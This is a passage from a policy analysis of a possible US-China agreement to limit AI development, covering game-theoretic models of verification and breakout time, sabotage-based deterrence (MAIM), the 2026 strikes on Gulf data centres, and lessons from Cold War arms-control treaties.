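Verification can change the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both governments sign an agreement, and if inspectors catch one of them cheating, both go back to racing and get 1. If racing alone pays T and inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability d, cheating is worth:

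d × 1 + (1 − d) × T

Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so cheating stops paying when d is at least (T − 3) ÷ (T − 1).

| Payoff from racing alone | Share of violations inspectors must catch |
|---|---|
| 4 | One-third (33%) |
| 10 | Seven-ninths (78%) |
| 100 | 97 in 99 (98%) |

Officials who believe AI will give a decisive advantage therefore need inspections to catch a larger share of violations before they will sign. Two officials could agree that an inspection system catches half of all violations and still disagree about signing, because one thinks a secret lead is worth 4 and the other thinks it is worth 10. The required share never reaches 100%, but it can reach 98%, which is far more than anyone can promise for small hidden sites.

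*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same rule to a more detailed model of a pause between two countries. With its illustrative payoffs, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a government that weighs the gains and losses of cheating. But a government that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of going undetected. If its rival would accept only a 10% chance of missing the cheating, the pause would need about six times as much monitoring, which on Gan's numbers would cost over three times what either country gains from the pause.

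These calculations assume that inspectors never accuse an honest government, which is optimistic given the false alarms from Kimpson's power monitor. If an honest government faced a 25% chance of a false accusation that restarted the race, keeping the agreement would be worth 2.5 instead of 3. Since racing alone is worth 4, inspectors would then have to catch half of all violations to deter cheating, up from a third.

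Good verification does not guarantee cooperation. In Gan's model, both countries racing remains a stable outcome even when a pause is possible, because neither gains by stopping alone.

### How a shared danger changes the game

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence resembles an assurance game more than a prisoner's dilemma. If superintelligence is powerful enough to defeat any army, it argues, losing control of it would be catastrophic for the winner too.

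The earlier numbers can show the effect. Suppose that whenever at least one government races, there is a 15% chance of a disaster that costs each of them 10. If racing alone would otherwise pay 4, the outcomes are now worth:

- both hold back: 3
- race alone: 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 10 = 1.9
- both race: 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 10 = −0.65
- hold back alone: 0.85 × 0 − 0.15 × 10 = −1.5

When both governments fear the same disaster, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, in which each is better off holding back if the other does too. A government should hold back if it thinks the other is at least 44% likely to do so. But holding back alone is still the worst outcome, because that government faces the same danger and also loses the race. Two governments that fear the same disaster can therefore keep racing if each doubts that the other will hold back.

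The more a government values winning, the less likely fear of disaster is to make it accept a joint pause. If racing alone would be worth 10 to a government without the risk of disaster, the harm from disaster would have to be about 37 on the same scale before it preferred the pause to winning. Hawks and doves may therefore agree on the chance of disaster but disagree about a pause, because they value victory differently.

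The 15% comes from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which bases it on surveys of AI researchers. The paper's model also includes the gap between the countries and their uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. Depending on these factors, both countries pause, both race, or both would pause if they trusted each other. In a fourth case, the leader pauses out of caution and the follower sees a chance to overtake.

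In this model, rivals are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, and the temptation grows when they are confident that superintelligence is possible. Rapid progress can therefore push governments towards racing, because the prize looks closer, but also towards agreement, because the danger looks more real.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can serve each country's self-interest, though they admit the conditions for one currently look limited. They expect those conditions to improve because concern is rising, and cite a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. The poll did not measure how leaders in Washington or Beijing weigh the danger of superintelligence against losing to each other. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its co-author Aguirre has proposed a compute limit of his own.

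### Breakout time

Catching a cheat helps only if the other government can still act before the cheat's advantage becomes irreversible. An agreement therefore has to satisfy:

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time

Breakout time is a term from nuclear inspections for the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Inspectors can estimate it from the state's uranium stocks and enrichment plants, then visit often enough to notice an attempt. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that nobody has a comparable science for AI, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly and researchers do not fully understand how training compute translates into performance.

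Estimates differ widely as a result. The estimate for Plan A's hidden chips was more than a decade. Gan begins with 12 months because, in his example, the leader makes no progress while the other country secretly resumes its whole programme.

Gan's main finding is that breakout time shrinks during a pause. He assumes that both countries keep installing chips, with compute doubling every six months, so a country that starts cheating later has more chips to use.

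| Length of the pause so far | Time the follower needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| 12 months | 8.6 months |
| 24 months | 5.7 months |

Inspectors would have to detect violations faster as the pause went on. Taking ten months to discover one would be soon enough at the start but too late a year afterwards. Faster detection costs more, and after about 19 months it would cost more than the pause is worth to the two countries. Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend Gan's 19-month limit to about 32 months, and doubling the cost would make the pause impossible from the start.

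These figures depend on the number of chips continuing to grow. A cap on new chips would slow the decline, which is a good reason for an agreement to limit both chip numbers and the size of training runs. Gan also assumes that overtaking a paused rival is valuable in itself. In his example, the leader restarts after three years and still reaches the final stage of AI development first, so the cheating country gains only if it can exploit a temporary lead.

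Offering China chips in exchange for limits might persuade it to sign, but it would also leave Washington less time to respond if China cheated. In the model, a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

### Promises that may not last

A government may make a sincere promise today and later become strong enough to profit from breaking it, which political scientists call the commitment problem. Its rival can foresee this and refuse to agree, because inspectors can report what a government is doing now but not what it will want to do once it is stronger.

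If the United States offered a freeze that preserved its lead and promised never to use that lead against China, a later president with far more capable AI might decide the promise was not worth keeping. China could not prevent that by counting chips. China would also have trouble making its own promises credible. If it agreed to limits in exchange for advanced chips, the United States would have to trust it to keep to those limits after receiving the chips.

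American writing about AI gives Beijing some reason to worry. Katzke and Futerman cite an essay in which Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, advocated using powerful AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, leaving the United States as the only superpower.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how Washington might convince rivals that it would not use such an advantage to dominate them. These assurances would have to last only until the balance of power changed or the rivals gained strength in other ways. The paper presents this as an option worth comparing with others, without claiming that it is the best.

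A physical constraint would be more convincing than a promise alone. If the leading country's chips needed permission from both governments to run, as Aguirre suggests, a later president could not break the promise simply by changing policy. But the president could order engineers to remove the control, so China would also need to know how long that would take. The commitment problem would then depend partly on this breakout time, which inspectors have some chance of estimating.

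### When inspections help an attacker

Inspections create their own commitment problem. Governments can usually make cheating visible by letting inspectors look wherever they like. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why governments so rarely accept this, even when a deal would leave both sides better off.

One explanation is that inspections reveal too much. An inspector who checks a base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. The inspecting government might then gain more by using that knowledge than by keeping the agreement, and it cannot credibly promise not to use it. On this account, Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors even after it had stopped its weapons programmes because it feared that the United States would use what the inspectors saw to overthrow the regime.

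An agreement has to let inspectors see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the government that sent them prefers to attack or start arming. Suppose any system that caught more than 60% of violations would reveal too much. If the payoff from racing alone is 4, a system that catches between 33% and 60% of violations would be acceptable to both governments. If the payoff is 10, inspectors have to catch 78% to deter cheating, which is above the 60% limit, so no system is acceptable to both.

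Coe and Vaynman expect this conflict to be worse when the restricted activity is small, resembles civilian work, or takes place near other secrets. Large data centres partly avoid some of these problems, because they are few and conspicuous and many belong to private companies. However, banned training uses the same chips as permitted work, and the site may also serve the armed forces. Coe and Vaynman think a state that controls the press and keeps more of its affairs secret has more to lose from inspections, so inspections would probably harm China more than the United States.

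Governments can avoid the conflict by limiting only what they can check from outside. A cap on the number of very large sites might work this way, since satellites can usually find them, but a rule about what the chips compute would not. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add in *Dual Use Deception* that governments do not want to restrict valuable civilian uses of a technology along with its military ones. A simple external limit on AI chips would restrict both, so governments would have to give up more to accept it.

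In Coe and Vaynman's theory, if inspections revealed nothing useful to an attacker, some level of monitoring would support an agreement no matter how much a state could gain by cheating, even if it expected a decisive victory. Devices that report compliance without exposing a site's secrets could therefore allow an agreement that ordinary inspections would rule out. Like Gan, though, Coe and Vaynman assume that inspectors never raise a false alarm.

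### Sceptics and their critics

Some sceptics doubt that better inspections would help at all. The American strategist Colin Gray subtitled his 1992 book *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. NIPP (2026), a paper from the American think tank National Institute for Public Policy, cites Gray and mocks the idea that hostile states would limit "the capabilities they deem critical to their political goals". The paper is about arms control in general, but Washington and Beijing both clearly regard AI as critical.

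War on the Rocks takes the opposite view of the record, finding that arms control is possible both when relations are tense and when they are better. A government can also consider a capability critical and still prefer that neither side have more of it. Gray's argument is much stronger when one government expects to win, because that government then has little reason to accept an agreement that leaves neither side ahead.

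*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes the pessimistic case in mathematical form. It measures a country's security as:

own AI capability − ψ × rival's AI capability

One paper argues that a country that slows down for safety loses security if its rival carries on, so both cut safety work to the minimum. It also argues that defeat by a rival is an immediate threat, while losing control of AI lies in the future.

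This formula has no term for a disaster that harms both countries. If they are equally matched and ψ is 1, their security is zero whether they pause together or race together, so they gain nothing from an agreement. With a shared disaster added to the formula, they would again gain from pausing. The point about timing is harder to dismiss, since leaders often discount distant dangers, though an accident that brought the danger closer would weaken that point.

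The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel and colleagues report that it pointed to Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a path to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. This is a strong objection to the United States stopping alone, but the main treaty proposals do not recommend that. Wu's plan shows what a Chinese company will do without limits. It is not evidence of what Beijing would accept if American companies had to stop too.

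Another objection is that any agreement would be unstable because a member could gain so much by leaving. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) accepts that states might suddenly defect from an agreement based on verification, but argues that verification would reduce the reward for defecting by making it harder for a defector to build a large lead.

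The politics could also change. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), Vaynman argues in a later book that uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control between adversaries possible. If so, a refusal by the present leaders would be weak evidence that their successors would also refuse.

### Who would punish a cheat?

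In the game, a government punishes a rival's cheating by returning to the race. It can do so without anyone's permission, and once its rival is racing, it scores 1 instead of 0 by racing too. But a second racer can increase the danger that led both governments to sign the agreement.

A government's fear of AI can make it want an agreement but also make its threat to leave less believable. With Gan's numbers, a wronged country that restarts recovers strategic influence worth 1.2 and loses 0.8 through spending and extra risk. If it valued its survival, apart from any strategic influence, four times as highly as Gan assumes, the loss would rise to 1.4 and it would do better to keep waiting.

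Governments may also hesitate to act on violations for political reasons. NIPP complains that Washington is usually reluctant to do so because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If Beijing expected the same reluctance over AI, even excellent detection would do less to deter it from cheating.

Scher and colleagues propose other penalties, including sanctions, visa bans and export controls on chips and the equipment to make them. If those failed, members would disrupt the forbidden project. They think a coalition led by the United States and China could force nearly any other country to comply, which is plausible as long as the two control most of the chips and the coalition includes the countries that make them. This leaves open the question of who would force the United States or China to comply.

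Losing access to chips would hurt China as long as it depended on foreign suppliers, but it could keep using the chips it already had. China has no similar power over American chip supplies, though it does have leverage over minerals. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* notes that China answered earlier American controls with bans on critical minerals and rare earths. Such restrictions take months to have much effect, whereas a data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in three days. Sanctions are therefore better suited to responding to a slow violation, or to punishing a fast one afterwards.

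### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Sabotage would work faster than an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence based on it, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If one country made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could secretly spoil a training run, launch a cyberattack or, as a last resort, physically attack the data centre. In theory, no country would make the attempt because it would expect this response.

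The name MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate. MAIM needs no treaty or inspectors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, see an advantage in it because mutual deterrence would slow both countries down, whereas a race speeds them up.

Critics of the proposal doubt that its threat would work. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. One of the three later wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat isn't credible, because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

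A government would also have to know when to strike. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals would find each other's progress harder to observe than the plan's inventors acknowledge. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* says that deterrence needs a level of progress that rivals can detect early enough to stop anyone from building superintelligence. A government acting on poor information may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

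Sabotage may also become harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and secret interference, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the stand-off would be dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that no superpower would remain passive while a rival gained an insurmountable lead, so threats of sabotage are likely in any case. They think governments could turn the impulse to sabotage into deterrence with the right stabilising measures.

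Joint control could supply some of what MAIM lacks. With a compute threshold, each government would know which projects the other considered intolerable, and inspectors could report whether anyone had crossed the threshold. But a government that had such inspections would have less need for sabotage, so the threat of sabotage would matter mainly if the inspectors had to leave.

### Could sabotage lead to war?

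A treaty could also make force a penalty. MIRI refers to an earlier proposal under which signatories would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Striking a small country would risk a limited war, while striking the United States or China would risk a nuclear one.

Katzke and Futerman explain why a government might take that risk. If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear weapons, waiting for a rival to build it might look as dangerous as attacking. A government could also be more willing to attack if it hoped that a cyberattack or a conventional strike would stay limited, but the other side might escalate. In one war game about a race for transformative AI, players who had fallen behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

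Secrecy does not easily solve this problem. Katzke and Futerman argue that if China could steal American research, it would keep up, and the United States would gain little from racing. If security were good enough to prevent theft, they argue, China would have more reason to attack.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it hard to imagine either country going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless computing. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the paper also notes that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

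The Cairo Review warns that uncertainty about how close a rival was to a decisive advantage could lead either government to consider attacking data centres, or lead Beijing to act against Taiwan. Inspections could correct a mistaken belief before anyone acted on it, which is an argument for them even if they cannot enforce a limit.

### The 2026 strikes on Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, a data-centre standards body, called this the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the Bahrain site because it hosted American military work. Amazon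 declined to comment on this.

After the strikes, fires broke out, the authorities cut the power, and water from the firefighting ruined more equipment. More than six months later, one site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that some customers lost their data permanently.

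The strikes show that conventional weapons can disable a data centre for months, but they are a poor test of MAIM. The targets were ordinary cloud facilities, and there is no sign that Iran was trying to stop a frontier training run. Neither host country has nuclear weapons, both are close to Iran, and the war had already begun. An attack on Colossus 2 or Horinger would have to get past the defences of a nuclear power and risk starting a war.

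AI data centres are usually bigger targets than the sites Iran hit, and each gigawatt costs at least $50 billion. The 5-gigawatt complex planned in the Emirates would therefore put some $250 billion within easy reach of Iranian drones. Hindustan Times reports that Emirati officials have discussed drone defences and building data centres underground. An underground site would be harder to destroy but also harder for satellites to find, so preparing for an attack could make a joint limit harder to verify.

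## What does the history of arms control between rivals show?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union limited several kinds of weapons and eventually let each other's inspectors stand at the gates of their missile factories. Rivalry alone therefore doesn't rule out an agreement. But some proposals for data centres share features with arms control plans that failed.

### The Baruch Plan

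In June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a US plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all work that could lead to a bomb, including uranium mining and enrichment. It would also search all countries for secret work, and no government could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, would give them up.

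Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which governments would ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and discuss controls afterwards. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could look for a secret Soviet bomb project, which did exist. Neither country would go first, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

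*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They warn that rivals won't regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Zaidi and Dafoe also attribute the plan's failure to growing Cold War tension, fears about sovereignty, secrecy and domestic politics. Fairer terms might not have saved it, because Stalin might have refused any plan that admitted inspectors.

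A freeze on data centres at their current size would repeat the mistake of the Baruch Plan by preserving the American lead. MIRI's draft treaty avoids part of this problem because the United States and China would stop at the same time and each would keep a veto. The veto makes the draft easier to sign, but it also means the treaty's council could not punish either country.

Zaidi and Dafoe find some encouragement in the years 1944 to 1951, when, they argue, the shock of the bomb led powerful people to consider proposals that would normally have sounded naive, including giving up the American nuclear monopoly. This supports the view that frightened leaders can change their minds quickly. It also shows that willingness to discuss a radical plan may run out before anyone agrees on the terms.

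### A ban without inspectors

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968. President Nixon ended the American programme the next year, partly because such weapons added little to the power of a country with nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons, but it has no inspectors. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

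The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but expanded its biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

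Satellites could photograph suspected biological weapons plants but could not show what was growing in the fermenters, which can also make vaccines. Negotiators spent six years on a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of American biotechnology companies and defence laboratories.

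A limit on small training runs would face a similar difficulty, because a few dozen AI chips fit in an ordinary building and have many legitimate uses. The understanding on military AI that Treasury Secretary Bessent announced after the Shenzhen summit also has no provision for inspectors.

### Missile limits checked by satellite

In January 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range nuclear missiles and bombers, and on defences against them. It had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, which showed little interest in the freeze. By the time formal talks began in November 1969, the two countries had roughly equal numbers of land-based missiles. They signed two agreements in May 1972.

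The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted the United States and the Soviet Union to two small defensive sites each. An interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. Washington accepted a higher number of launchers for the Soviet Union because the United States led in bombers and in missiles with several warheads. A bargain over compute would be harder to balance because the United States leads in almost everything such a treaty would count.

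Both countries used satellites and other equipment outside the rival's territory to check compliance. They promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide missiles from them. These promises let the agreements work without inspectors on the ground, who might also have learned how to attack the bases they visited.

But a satellite can count silos more easily than the warheads inside a missile. The interim agreement limited launchers, so each country fitted more warheads to each missile, and their arsenals grew by thousands of warheads over the next decade. A treaty that limited only the number of large data centres would encourage the same response, because companies could obey it while filling each site with faster chips.

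The agreements held fairly well. Both countries largely respected the launcher limits beyond the original five years, and the missile-defence treaty lasted until the United States left it in 2002. In 1983 American satellites found a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that broke the treaty. The Soviet Union took six years to admit the violation and then agreed to dismantle the radar. That delay was tolerable because the radar by itself could not change the balance of power, but a data centre with 100,000 H100s could exceed every training limit proposed so far within ten months.

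### Inspectors at the factory gate

In November 1981 President Reagan proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union had far more of these missiles and refused. It walked out of the talks in 1983, when American missiles began to arrive in Europe, and returned in 1985. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader that March, wanted to reduce military spending and tension with the West. He accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had long treated as spying.

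The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. A country ahead in one kind of weapon can therefore agree to give up more than its rival. But the two countries were roughly equal in overall nuclear strength, so Moscow did not have to give up a decisive advantage.

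The inspectors worked in several ways:

- They visited bases and compared the missiles there with each government's declaration.
- They watched crews destroy the missiles.
- They returned at short notice to look for any that remained.
- For 13 years, they monitored the gate of one missile factory in each country.

The Soviet factory at Votkinsk kept making a permitted long-range missile whose first stage resembled that of a banned one. American inspectors could measure vehicles as they left and X-ray some of their loads without entering the production halls. Harack and colleagues say that new methods of checking missiles gave politicians more options and eventually made the treaty possible.

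Hickey, also covered in Hatz's review, concludes from the INF Treaty that engineers should make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. In a data centre, slow connections between groups of chips could do this, and inspectors who checked the cables would need to see less of the company's data.

The factory inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 Washington publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The alleged violation came after regular inspections had stopped. The treaty collapsed in 2019, after more than thirty years.

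### The nuclear inspectorate and Iraq

Ireland first called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958. Governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ten years later, and it took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the IAEA account for their nuclear material. Five countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, kept their bombs and promised only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

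The United States and the Soviet Union were mostly on the same side in negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think this cooperation became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both saw that they would benefit from limiting the spread of the weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that governments will reach a broad AI agreement until the major powers have a similar understanding of what makes AI competition stable. The treaty is therefore a good precedent for the United States and China jointly restricting countries such as the United Arab Emirates or Malaysia, but a weaker one for restricting each other.

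Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and declared some nuclear material. IAEA inspectors regularly checked this material at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found no significant discrepancy. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on a bomb in other buildings at the centre and at sites the inspectors had never visited. The agency had limited powers to look beyond declared material and did not fully use them.

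After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. They used satellite images and information from a defector to find Iraq's nuclear programme. In June 1991 they photographed trucks carrying uranium-enrichment equipment away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads.

The IAEA approved a reform called the Additional Protocol in 1997. Countries that adopt it must declare far more of their nuclear industry and admit inspectors to more places at short notice. Inspectors may also wipe surfaces for dust, because tiny particles can reveal that someone has enriched uranium nearby. More than 140 countries have adopted the protocol, but it remains voluntary.

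The Iraqi case is a reason not to rely on good records from declared data centres. The original agreement would have to include the right to visit other places, because the IAEA needed six years and a major scandal to obtain that right.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been fairly successful. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test.

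### How long agreements take

None of the five proposals produced working verification in under six years, and two never did.

| Proposal | Who was ahead? | What could others check? | First proposal to working verification | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | United States, with the only bombs | Everything from mines to weapons, under the plan | 1946, never achieved | Governments never agreed |
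| Biological Weapons Convention | Unclear, because both programmes were secret | Nothing | 1968, never achieved | The Soviet Union broke it from the start |
| 1972 missile agreements | Roughly level | Launchers and radars, by satellite | 1964 to 1972: 8 years | Mostly, until 2002 |
| INF Treaty | Soviet Union, in this class of missile | Missiles, bases and factory gates | 1981 to 1988: 7 years | Until 2019, though Washington alleged earlier cheating |
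| NPT | The nuclear powers, over everyone else | Civilian nuclear material | 1958 to 1972: 14 years | Mostly, but Iraq cheated and North Korea left |

AI changes a great deal in seven years. OpenAI needed only four to go from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Better algorithms would also weaken a treaty while diplomats negotiated it. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, close to the middle estimates. A model that 80,000 H100s could train in a year when talks began would, seven years later, need only:

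80,000 ÷ 3⁷ ≈ 37 H100s

Inspectors would begin by looking for some of the largest buildings in the world and end up looking for five servers.

These totals exaggerate how long the work has to take, because governments spent much of the time refusing to negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty less than three years after resuming talks in 1985, and the first inspections followed within seven months. MIRI hopes its treaty could take effect within one or two years of being proposed, which would still require a faster pace.

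The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a nuclear test ban in 1958 but could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year. The United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union offered three. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought those two countries close to nuclear war. In July 1963 the three governments settled a treaty in less than two weeks. Fear helped the leaders act quickly, but they reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, the only kind that seemed to need inspectors on the ground. A similar bargain on AI might cover only the largest training runs.

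Technology could also cause more delay than it did in the Cold War. American satellites had been photographing Soviet missile sites for years before the 1969 talks, whereas Harack and colleagues estimate that checks on data-centre computing could still need five years of work.

### Nuclear arms control in 2026

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

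No treaty has replaced New START. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discuss a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep respecting the treaty's main limits. Washington wanted a new agreement that included China, but by December it was negotiating with neither Russia nor China. Some Cold War measures to prevent accidents and misunderstandings remain in force between the United States and Russia. China has barely any such measures with the United States, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*.

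The three presidents' Shenzhen declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), contains one sentence about a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It sets no limits, dates or inspections. The three countries have held formal nuclear discussions with Britain and France since 2010 without producing any arms control.

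China has traditionally refused to negotiate nuclear limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi left this condition out of his statement in Shenzhen. That may be a small concession, but Trump said the same morning that China had responded to his requests by asking whether he would give up 2,000 American weapons. The last American and Chinese meeting on nuclear arms control was in November 2023, and Beijing declined to hold another, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan.

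Hindustan Times' *Nuclear-arms control is on hold until China catches up* argues that China will not join three-way talks on limits before it reaches parity. China has about 620 warheads, roughly a third of the 1,780 or so that the United States and Russia each hold ready for use. The Pentagon expects China to pass 1,000 by 2030 and to reach its initial target in about 2035. Mutual misunderstanding also makes agreement harder. *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao, 2026) says that widening gaps in perception increasingly shape the nuclear relationship, more than deliberate strategy does.

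This is a bad sign for an agreement on AI. China has less than a fifth as much compute as the United States, so it is further behind in compute than in warheads. If it insists on parity there too, and Epoch AI is right that Huawei will fall further behind, China may never be ready to negotiate. The Soviet Union similarly ignored the American freeze proposal of 1964 and negotiated after it had caught up.

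The rule may not apply to every kind of limit. ECFR suggests that China might accept the old New START ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It cites the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China would probably stay below 700 even if it loaded every launcher. A cap on the size of data centres could appeal to Beijing for the same reason if Chinese sites were still below it. American companies would then have to make most of the cuts, so the objection would come from Washington.

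### Uranium and AI chips

Governments can count AI chips, much as they can count the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb requires, and the chips come from even fewer suppliers. The number of large data centres is also manageable. The IAEA already oversees about 1,300 facilities and other locations, close to the upper estimate of the number of data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds further similarities between nuclear and AI verification. In both fields, inspectors must monitor companies as well as governments, protect secrets, and track items with peaceful and military uses. According to Hatz, Baker concludes that AI could be about as manageable as nuclear weapons if governments focus on hardware and develop verification methods in advance. Baker also warns that states will probably accept less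 of a burden from verification for AI because they consider it a lower priority, though that could change as the dangers become more pressing.

Nuclear inspectors know much more precisely what they are looking for than data-centre inspectors would. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, and aims to detect the loss of that amount within a month. Physics determines the approximate quantity, but nobody can calculate an equivalent for compute, and the limits in proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check independently, while researchers have no comparable way to detect that an AI system will cause harm. Inspectors can count chips, but this measures capacity rather than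 danger, much as counting silos did in 1972.

Cheating is also harder to detect with AI than with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can find traces of past uranium enrichment in dust samples, but a chip looks the same after training a banned model. A thief can also copy a stolen model many times, which is impossible with a stolen bomb. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) adds that nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, and predicts that AI weapons will be neither. This objection is much stronger against rules on finished models than against limits on the largest training sites, which are expensive and hard to hide.

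The civilian value of AI may be the greatest obstacle. The INF Treaty did not require either country to give up anything its economy needed. Under the NPT, a country can give up nuclear weapons and still run power stations, often by buying fuel from abroad so that it needs no enrichment plant. Governments could offer such a bargain on AI only if people could enjoy most of its benefits without the restricted models. MIRI's draft would leave existing chatbots running, but companies are investing because they expect future models to be worth far more.

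Governments also disagree more about the danger of AI than they did about nuclear weapons. Hiroshima had shown what a nuclear weapon could do before Baruch presented his plan, whereas the catastrophes that MIRI fears from AI have not happened. If one did, it might settle whether AI is dangerous, but the two governments would still have to agree on who should stop first. The 1946 talks failed on that question even though nobody doubted the danger.

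## Which smaller steps are possible now, and what could widen them?

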